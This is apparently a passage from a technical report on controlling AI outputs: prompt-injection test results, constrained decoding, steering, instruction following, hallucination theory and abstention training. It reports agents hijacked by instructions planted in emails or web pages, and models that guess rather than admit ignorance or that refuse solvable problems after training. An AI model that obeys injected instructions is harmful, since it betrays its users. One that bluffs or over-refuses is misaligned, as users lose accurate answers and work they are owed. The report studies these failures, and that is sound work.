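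Such training matters most when an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker that includes a test of it. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, but it funds the public ones itself and publishes the results. The table shows how often at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeded. The tracker's figures are taken from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

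| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models did almost as well as Google's. Models with downloadable weights generally did worse, which matters to companies that want to run a model on their own machines.

The success rate of prompt injection depends on the number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results from July in which a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 38%. Repeated attacks evidently keep failing in some situations and succeed easily in others, so the single-attempt rate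 is not enough to calculate the rate for 15 attempts.

The choice of test matters as much. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and on that benchmark Sol was the most resistant and Luna the least, with 43.9% of attacks on Luna succeeding within 15 attempts. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, where attacks succeeded on average 2.94% of the time against Luna and 3.77% against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so a supplier who quotes a single low percentage may be quoting the result of the easiest test.

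*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Schneier thinks such attacks are impossible to prevent in general, though he thinks defenses against specific attacks are getting much better. Even if only 2.3% of attacks succeed, an assistant that reads strangers' emails should not be able to send money without some check outside the model. The payment software could refuse new recipients until a person approves them, which would work no matter how badly an email had misled the model.

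### Constrained decoding

Training makes a forbidden output less likely, while constrained decoding makes it impossible. Before each token is drawn, a program works out which tokens the required format allows, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in A} p_j}$$

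Suppose an insurer's assistant must answer either "Covered" or "Not covered" when asked whether a policy covers a leak. Only three tokens have any probability of being the first in its answer.

| First token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 30% | 60% |
| Not | 20% | 40% |
| The | 50% | 0% |

The output now always has the right form, but the answer may have changed. Suppose that nine in ten of the sentences starting with "The" would have told the customer that the policy doesn't cover the leak, and that "Not" would have led half the time to "Not covered" and half the time to "Not sure". Without the mask, the model would have answered "not covered" 55% of the time, "covered" 35%, and "not sure" 10%. With the mask, it answers "covered" 60% of the time, because the mask removed "The", the token that began most of the "not covered" answers.

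Masking looks only one token ahead, which causes a second distortion. The program could instead let the model write whole answers freely and discard those in the wrong form. "Covered" makes up 30% of the free answers and "Not covered" 10%, so 75% of the accepted answers would be "Covered". Masking gives 60%, because it allows every "Not" and then forces "covered" to follow, even where the model would have written "sure". In this case neither method recovers the model's original leaning. A better design lets the model reason in free text first and applies the mask only to the final verdict. Even then, a required format can reduce accuracy, as a later section discusses.

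Constrained decoding works very well for structured data, answers from a fixed list, and commands to other software. It guarantees that the output has the required form, provided that the masking program has no bugs and the model finishes before reaching its output limit. It cannot enforce politeness or truth, because no program can list the tokens that would make a sentence polite or true.

A strict format can also rule out other instructions. Anand and Chattaraj give an example in which GPT-5-mini received a prompt with eight instructions. It obeyed the one to write JSON without warning that this made four of the others impossible to follow, including one for a section heading and one for text entirely in lower case.

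### Activation steering

The last method works inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each position as a long list of numbers, its activations. To steer towards formality, an engineer can record the activations on formal and informal texts and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector $v$ that points roughly from informal to formal. While the model writes, the engineer adds a multiple of it to the activations $h$:

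$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α (unrelated to the one in the controllable set) sets the strength. The effect is easiest to see at the last layer, where the score of token $i$ is approximately the product $w_i \cdot h$ of the activations and a fixed vector for that token. Steering adds $\alpha\,(w_i \cdot v)$ to the score. At a temperature of 1, it therefore multiplies the odds of token $i$ against token $j$ by

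$$e^{\alpha\,(w_i-w_j)\cdot v}$$

If $(w_i-w_j)\cdot v$ is 0.5, a strength of 2 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a strength of 10 by 148. So a weak setting may change little, while a strong one can overwhelm the rest of the model's computation and make the text repetitive or incoherent. Engineers usually steer at a middle layer, and the effect is harder to predict there because later layers transform the change.

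Earlier versions of the idea include CTRL (2019), which trained a model to obey codes at the start of the text, and PPLM (2019), which used a small classifier to adjust a model's activations as it wrote. Steering suits properties that vary by degree, such as formality, and it takes no space in the prompt. But it needs access to the model's internals, which most sellers of closed models don't give. If the formal examples used to build the vector were also longer or about different subjects, the vector will carry those differences too. Steering also comes with no bound on how often the output will miss the target. The *GenCtrl* test could in principle supply one, but its published experiments varied only the prompts.

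### Testing the constraints together

Real prompts contain many instructions, and a model that follows each one reliably can still seldom follow all of them. If it follows each of 20 instructions 97% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all 20 in

$$0.97^{20} = 54\%$$

of its answers. The true figure could lie anywhere between 40%, if no two failures ever fell in the same answer, and 97%, if they all fell in the same few answers. To satisfy all 20 in 95% of answers under independence, the model would have to follow each one 99.7% of the time. LeCun's argument about errors compounding over tokens uses the same arithmetic.

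The table compares measured results with what independence would predict from the average rate per instruction.

| Test | Instructions at once | Each followed | All followed | All, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 20 | 97% | – | 54% |
| GPT-4o, format instructions | 10 | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Vasileva, 15 models pooled | 8 | 41% | 5.7% | 0.08% |
| Xu and colleagues, judged items, 14 models | 6.8 on average | 90.6% | 53–77% | 51% |

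The GPT-4o result, which Kutomanov recounts from earlier work, fits independence almost exactly. Vasileva's result is much further from it, but most of the difference probably comes from pooling models. If one model follows 90% of instructions and another 10%, their average is 50%, and raising that to the eighth power predicts that all eight instructions will be followed 0.4% of the time. Calculated separately, the first model would follow all eight 43% of the time and the second almost never, for an average of about 22%.

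Vasileva's study is the most systematic of these. It gave 15 models 4,527 prompts with between 1 and 12 constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and excluded impossible combinations. Within each model, and for a given number of constraints, failures were only weakly related to one another. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, had less than a 50% chance of satisfying every constraint once a prompt had seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

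DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't fit the pattern of independent failures. It satisfied 22.4% of individual constraints and passed 22.4% of whole prompts, so it nearly always met either all of a prompt's constraints or none. It probably often reached its output limit before giving an answer, since it did better with a larger limit. An operator could quickly fix that by raising the limit.

Xu and colleagues spread the constraints over conversations of 4 to 10 user messages. To rule out impossible tasks, they kept only those that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every checkable constraint in 48.4% of tasks. Across all 14 models, the average was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, 20.5% for those with two, and 12.5% for those with three. Conversation length made no difference over this range, and the models met constraints from the first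 message as often as recent ones. Kutomanov cites a study of 50-message conversations in which compliance did decline.

Results would be better in most products, because many of these constraints are unusual, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position. Purpura and colleagues used 21 constraints closer to a marketing department's, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, followed them 93% of the time on average. Its failures were concentrated in five constraints: hitting a target readability score, using dashed lists, avoiding unsupported superlatives, and keeping to two length limits. If failures were independent, it would satisfy all 21 constraints in about 17% of answers, but the other 16 in about 82%. An operator may gain more from dropping the few instructions the model often fails to follow, or enforcing them afterwards with ordinary software, than from switching to a better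 model.

Some instructions contradict each other, so no model can follow them all. Anand and Chattaraj drew up to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22 and left in the contradictions because real prompts have them too. Models followed about 96% of instructions when given one. When given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Of the 231 possible pairs, 15 were logically impossible, such as a limit of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Almost any set of 20 would include one of these pairs, so contradictions in the prompts explain part of the decline. About 12% of the remaining pairs also failed together more often than expected. Testing every pair once takes few runs and finds most of these problems before customers encounter them.

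Models also seem to follow instructions better when each one applies to a definite part of the text. Goldstein and colleagues asked 17 models to write documents, some with constraints on particular sections and others with constraints on the whole. GPT-5.5 met 96% of the weighted constraints in the section tasks and 71% in the whole-document tasks, although the latter had far fewer constraints. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, and the much weaker GPT-5 nano did better on the whole-document tasks than on the section tasks. Still, a strong model will probably follow "put the fees in a table in section 2" more reliably than a general request for tables.

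The number of instructions a model can follow depends on the instructions. Kutomanov tried to measure the limit apart from their content by having GPT-4o mini replace words in meaningless text according to a list of rules. The model made 95% of replacements correctly with 37 or 38 rules, but when every word needed replacing, it reached that accuracy with only 18 or 19. The model is old and the task is artificial, so these numbers don't apply to a customer-service prompt, but a similar test on the operator's own instructions would show how many more the model could follow.

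When a program can check the whole set of instructions, the operator can have the model retry after a failure. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt. At best this raised the success rate by 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by more than 50. The models tended to fail the same prompts every time. Asking a model to check and correct its own answer added 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and nothing for Claude Opus 4.7. Retries are therefore useful for occasional slips, but after two or three failures on the same prompt it is better to send the case to a person or remove an instruction.

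## Why models state falsehoods, and how it is measured

A program can check a reply's length or format from the reply alone. To check whether a fee quoted in the reply is right, it has to compare the fee with either the facts themselves or a trusted document. A statement can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

Suppose a bank gives its assistant a fee schedule that lists a transfer at €5, but the bank has raised the fee to €6 and forgotten to update the file. An answer of €5 is then supported by the file but false, €6 is true but unsupported, and €4 is both false and unsupported. The bank can fix the €5 error by correcting the file, but the assistant could still answer €4 even if the file were correct.

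In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call statements that depart from a supplied text "closed-domain" hallucinations, and false statements made from memory "open-domain" ones. They see no statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, since anyone with the source can check the answer against it and discard the mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had reduced closed-domain hallucinations more than open-domain ones.

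Being wrong is also different from being overconfident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn, but the worse fault is that the model gave a date instead of saying it didn't know. "Possibly in summer, but I don't know" would also have been wrong, but much less misleading.

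A forecaster is calibrated if their stated confidence matches results, so that it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that, for some facts, a well-calibrated model that has only learned to predict text must produce falsehoods at a certain rate.

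A model can state falsehoods even when it imitates its training text faithfully. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing takes the share of items seen exactly once in a sample as the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A model that imitates such text faithfully must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no information about which date goes with which person, so 364 out of 365 of these statements will be false, which makes about 20% of all its birthday statements false.

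The facts seen once matter because their number indicates how many others the model never saw. A model may still remember a fact perfectly well after reading it only once.

The theorem itself covers a model that writes without a prompt, trained on $n$ documents that contain at most one such fact each and no errors. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

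where $m$ is the share of facts seen exactly once, $F$ is the number of true facts of this type, and $H$ is the number of similar-looking falsehoods. Calibration here concerns whole facts, not tokens: the pieces of information that the model writes with a given probability should turn up about that often in real text.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Far more false combinations are possible than true ones, so the third term is close to zero, and with ten million documents the last term is 0.2%. If half of all such posts appear only once, a calibrated model will invent lunches about half the time. For birthdays, this version of the bound is too loose to be useful. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82%, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from in the example.

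The theorem also leaves out some kinds of facts. Books and articles usually get several mentions, in catalogs and on their authors' web pages, so the theorem doesn't imply that models must invent references, although they became notorious for it. It also leaves out sums, which follow rules that a model can learn. Errors of these types have other causes, and better training or a different design could remove them. A practical test for someone building a product is how often a fact appears in public text. By this test, a model is safe to rely on for the capital of Australia but probably not for the opening hours of one bank branch.

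### Writing compared with judging

The 2025 paper reaches a tighter bound by a more general route. Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with an easier-looking task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from real text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from the set $E$ of all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. It computes the probability that it would write each statement and accepts those above a cutoff of $1/|E|$. If $V$ is the set of valid statements, then

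$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{error rate in judging}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in real text.

In the proof, a model that accepts a falsehood would write it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. So if it accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, it writes falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. If the model rejects valid statements, the probability that those statements have in real text must go somewhere. Hardly any of it can be on rejected valid statements, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with a probability of no more than $1/|E|$. Calibration limits how much can go to accepted statements, so the rest must be on falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test contributes only half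 of the judging error.

If a person's birthday is not in the model's training data, the best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It is right to reject the false dates but wrong to reject the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its judging error is 50%. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual writing error is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

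For a whole population, the paper proves a version that covers answers to questions and allows for training text in which people sometimes write "I don't know". If $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that give an answer found nowhere else, then with 99% probability

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With $s$ = 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is 15.3% for ten million examples and 18.9% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to 20%, so the bound cannot be much higher.

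### What the proofs assume

The birthday result assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, that every fact has one wording, that the training text has no errors, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text contains. None of these conditions holds in practice. Errors in the training text and unfamiliar questions would usually lead to more false answers, so most of the simplifications don't weaken the conclusion. A hidden pattern in the answers would weaken it, because a model could learn the pattern. For instance, first names go in and out of fashion, so a name can help a model guess someone's birth year, though not their birthday.

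Calibration is the most important assumption because post-training can undo it. Pretraining produces calibration more or less automatically. If the model gave statements above the cutoff too little probability, raising it would improve the model's predictions, so training makes that adjustment. Post-training optimizes for other things, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala regard this as a trade-off in which developers accept somewhat worse calibration in return for fewer hallucinations.

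A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because real text contains far fewer admissions of ignorance, which makes $\delta$ almost 1 and the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues give the slightly more useful example of a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. (Other impossibility proofs, which rest on the limits of computation, need a separate answer.) For a finished product, the theorems describe a choice between giving fewer answers and getting some of them wrong.

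The same bound would apply to a system that composed a page all at once but learned by imitating the same text, because any probability distribution over whole documents can also be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities. This counts against LeCun's view that models state falsehoods because they write one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala's theorems do not rule his view out entirely, because they ignore computing power, and a model with limited computing power may start a sentence that it then cannot finish truthfully.

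Many mistakes do not involve rare facts. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate inputs. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models also repeat myths from their training data, and can get a familiar trick question wrong, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Longer reasoning may well help with counting letters and answering trick questions, but it cannot supply a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday.

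### Why tests reward guessing

Finished models could say "I don't know" when they lack an answer, but many don't. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models answer the same 70 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right. The guessing model ranks higher on the leaderboard, with a score of 76 against 70, although it gave 24 false answers and the other model gave none.

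Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but may still rate "I don't know" below a reasonable answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that a new test for hallucinations won't change much while all the well-known benchmarks reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing.

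This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of a given model's guessing comes from benchmark scores and how much from other causes, such as human raters who like a confident tone. But the argument fits how models behaved at the time, as the results below show.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in advance. Some school exams do this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering beats abstaining when

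$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > t$$

The table gives the expected score from answering. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
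| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the earlier example would drop from 76 points to 52, while the honest model would stay at 70.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in research on hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues add that a test should state its confidence threshold in the instructions, and that popular benchmarks, including tests of programming, should adopt this rule. If the penalty is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious to make their models, and no level of caution is best for every test. Stating it lets the same model answer more readily at a 50% threshold than at 90%. Testers can then compare its answers across thresholds to see whether it becomes more accurate as the threshold rises.

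Builders can use the same formula to set their own threshold. If a right answer saves a bank a €10 phone call and a wrong one costs €90 to put right, the penalty is 9 and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. This requires a model that can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. There is good evidence that models have some information about this, both in what they say when asked and in their internal activations, but a model told to answer only when it is 90% sure may not apply that threshold accurately. The rule also penalizes all mistakes equally, so a date that is off by a day loses as many points as an invented court ruling.

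### How to read AA-Omniscience

The most widely quoted test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It asks difficult factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once and without tools. The test therefore measures how well a model answers from its training alone, and whether it declines questions it can't answer. Because it excludes tools, it is a poor guide to products that look things up.

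The test has three main scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score, from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The "hallucination rate" has a definition that few people would guess from its name:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

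The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of what it says is false. A model with 2,999 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%, while a model that refused to answer anything would have a rate of 0%. The second case is realistic, since the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the older version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

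The counts in the table are calculated from published scores and are approximate because those scores are rounded. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $r$ is the share of questions it answered correctly, then $r - 0.11(1-r) = 0.54$, which gives $r$ = 58.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions incorrectly.

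| Out of 3,000 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,760 | 2,040 |
| Wrong | 140 | 660 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 1,100 | 300 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

Fable knows more but Carbon is far more careful, so which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On these counts, Fable comes out ahead only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Carbon's total would still be positive and Fable's would be thousands of points below zero. This comparison assumes that telling the models about the penalty wouldn't change their behavior, but Fable might well become more careful.

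The last row of the table shows the share of the model's definite answers that were false. It is probably the most useful row to a buyer, because it is closest to what a user experiences. The 7% is not Carbon's error rate in everyday use, because the test questions are hard and Artificial Analysis removed those that most models could already answer.

News reports have confused these scores. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score of 54, which was the highest. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Carbon's rate is based on about 1,240 questions and has a margin of error of about two points, so the gap between the two rates is not due to chance. Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and therefore fewer than Carbon,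 or its net score would have put it among the top three.

Comparisons over time also need care, because the test has two versions. Version 1.1 replaced the original in October 2026, and most models score lower on it even though they have not become worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its hallucination rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Both figures came from the original version, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with Carbon's 11%.

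The longer trend is still clear. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the original test in November 2025, with 53% of answers right and a hallucination rate of 88%. So it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly and rarely declined. Only four of the 40 models tested then had more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, on a harder set of questions, Carbon got a similar share right but only about 5% wrong. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer. GPT-6 Astra also achieved a lower hallucination rate without losing accuracy. Both results suggest that developers could prevent most of the guessing seen in 2025, as Kalai and colleagues had argued, though neither shows that the way tests were scored had caused it.

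The scoring has begun to change too. Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. The rate counts for 5% of the total, and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results would gain from an extra guess only if it were at least 58% sure of being right. Another part of the index, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, still counts only right answers, so the model should always guess on those.

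Training on the published questions does not seem to have inflated scores here, though this is a common worry about public tests. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and the private questions, the average difference in net score was only 0.2 points.

### Testing support by a source

To test whether documents support a model's answer, a benchmark has to supply the documents and compare the answer with them. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, does this for legal work. For each of 120 tasks, a model receives the case files and writes a document such as a memo or a deposition summary. A grader model then lists statements that seem to contradict the files, cite something that isn't in them, or have no basis in them, and quotes the evidence. Another grader model re-examines every item on the list and dismisses those it finds unjustified.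 A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

This is much stricter than a percentage of correct statements, and probably closer to how a client would react. In Harvey's studies, legal experts often chose between two otherwise thorough answers based on hallucinations. But the check covers only the files, not citations of statutes and earlier cases, so a memo that reports every document faithfully but misstates the law could still pass. A law firm would need both this check and a separate one for truth, just as the bank needs both an assistant that follows the fee schedule and someone to keep the schedule up to date.

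## Making answers factual

A bank that wants its assistant to quote the right fee would normally start by giving the assistant the fee schedule, because this works with any model and needs no training. If false answers remain, the bank can train the model to say when it doesn't know, or add a detector that withholds doubtful answers. More demanding methods keep the error rate below a stated limit or have something outside the model check each answer.

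### Retrieval and citation

In retrieval, software looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. A typical program splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, reads the results, and searches again if necessary.

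Both steps have to succeed. If the software finds the right passage for 95% of questions, and the model reads it faithfully 97% of the time, the share of right answers is

$$0.95 \times 0.97 \approx 92\%$$

The search accounts for 5 percentage points of the 8% error rate and the reading for 3, so the bank should improve the search first. It could also teach the model to report when the search has found nothing useful, which would cut false answers from 8% to 3% even if the search found no more passages. The calculation assumes that the passages are true. If one in 50 is out of date, the share of right answers drops to 90%.

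The benefit of retrieval varies a lot between models. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two small models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Retrieval raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of right answers from 22.7% to 38.6% and cut its share of wrong ones from 61.4% to 46.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because fewer of its responses were "I don't know". Documents on the right subject may make a model more likely to answer even when they don't contain the answer.

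Commercial chatbots do much better on everyday questions, but they still give outdated and inconsistent answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026, and its staff graded the answers by hand. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation about sensitive subjects such as asylum. But they sometimes presented old figures as current, or gave one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK.

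TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples of their errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave an asylum support rate of £8.86 a week, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship, on some days but said 2022 on others.

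Gemini made one of its errors when asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. Gemini had evidently found current official figures, so a better search would not have helped, whereas DeepSeek seems to have answered the question about the prime minister without searching or by relying on an old page.

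The study is better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often they fail, because it used only 22 questions. Repeating them daily for ten weeks shows how much the answers vary but doesn't cover more subjects.

Retrieval also works only if someone has published the truth. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and counted 39 major errors in five months. Most of the chatbots it asked misidentified an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles.

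A citation lets a reader check an answer, but doesn't show that the source supports it. Which?, a British consumer organization, reported in a press release that Microsoft's Copilot listed it as a source for a travel question but didn't follow its advice. The startup Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain one, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the 36% is uncertain, but the finding about citations is plausible because a model that uses more sources has more to misread.

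Builders can make citations more useful by requiring the model to quote the sentence it relies on. Ordinary software can then confirm that the sentence appears in the source. This catches quotations the model invented, but not ones it misunderstood. For facts that change, such as fees and officeholders, the assistant should query a live record rather than search a collection of old pages.

Retrieval can also leave an error in the question uncorrected. The consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", and neither pointed out that the annual limit for these British tax-free savings accounts is £20,000. A search for investment advice may not turn up a page that gives the limit.

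### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions rewards guessing, as most tests do. TruthRL instead trains with a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training software samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", and both score −1, neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL they score −1 and 0, so training makes abstaining more likely and the wrong answer less likely. If the group also contained one right answer, its score of 1 would raise the average to 0, and abstaining would no longer beat it.

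The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average results on the four question sets, with retrieved documents. The first three columns are shares of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| 1 for right, −1 for anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

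Per 100 questions, a model trained with TruthRL gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones than a model trained for accuracy alone. This is an improvement unless a right answer does almost four times as much good as a wrong one does harm. But 30% of the answers the TruthRL model did give were still wrong, which would be too many for most products.

On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. An older method, R-Tuning, has a model try each training question many times and teaches it to say "I don't know" to those it never gets right. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama this way, it refused 91.3% of school mathematics problems, although it could solve 83% without this training. With TruthRL, Llama refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

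### How abstention training goes wrong

Training of this kind can teach a model to refuse everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, traced the problem to training data on which answering every question would lose points on average. For example, if a wrong answer costs 9 points and the model is right 70% of the time, it averages

$$0.7 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2$$

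points per question by always answering, and 0 by never answering. The best policy is to answer only the questions it is at least 90% sure of. But the easiest change for the training to make is to lower the probability of answering anything at all, because all questions share the same parameters.

Once the model has stopped answering, it is hard to train it to start again. If it answers with probability $p$, each update to its tendency to answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should counter this, but Che and colleagues proved that the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor.

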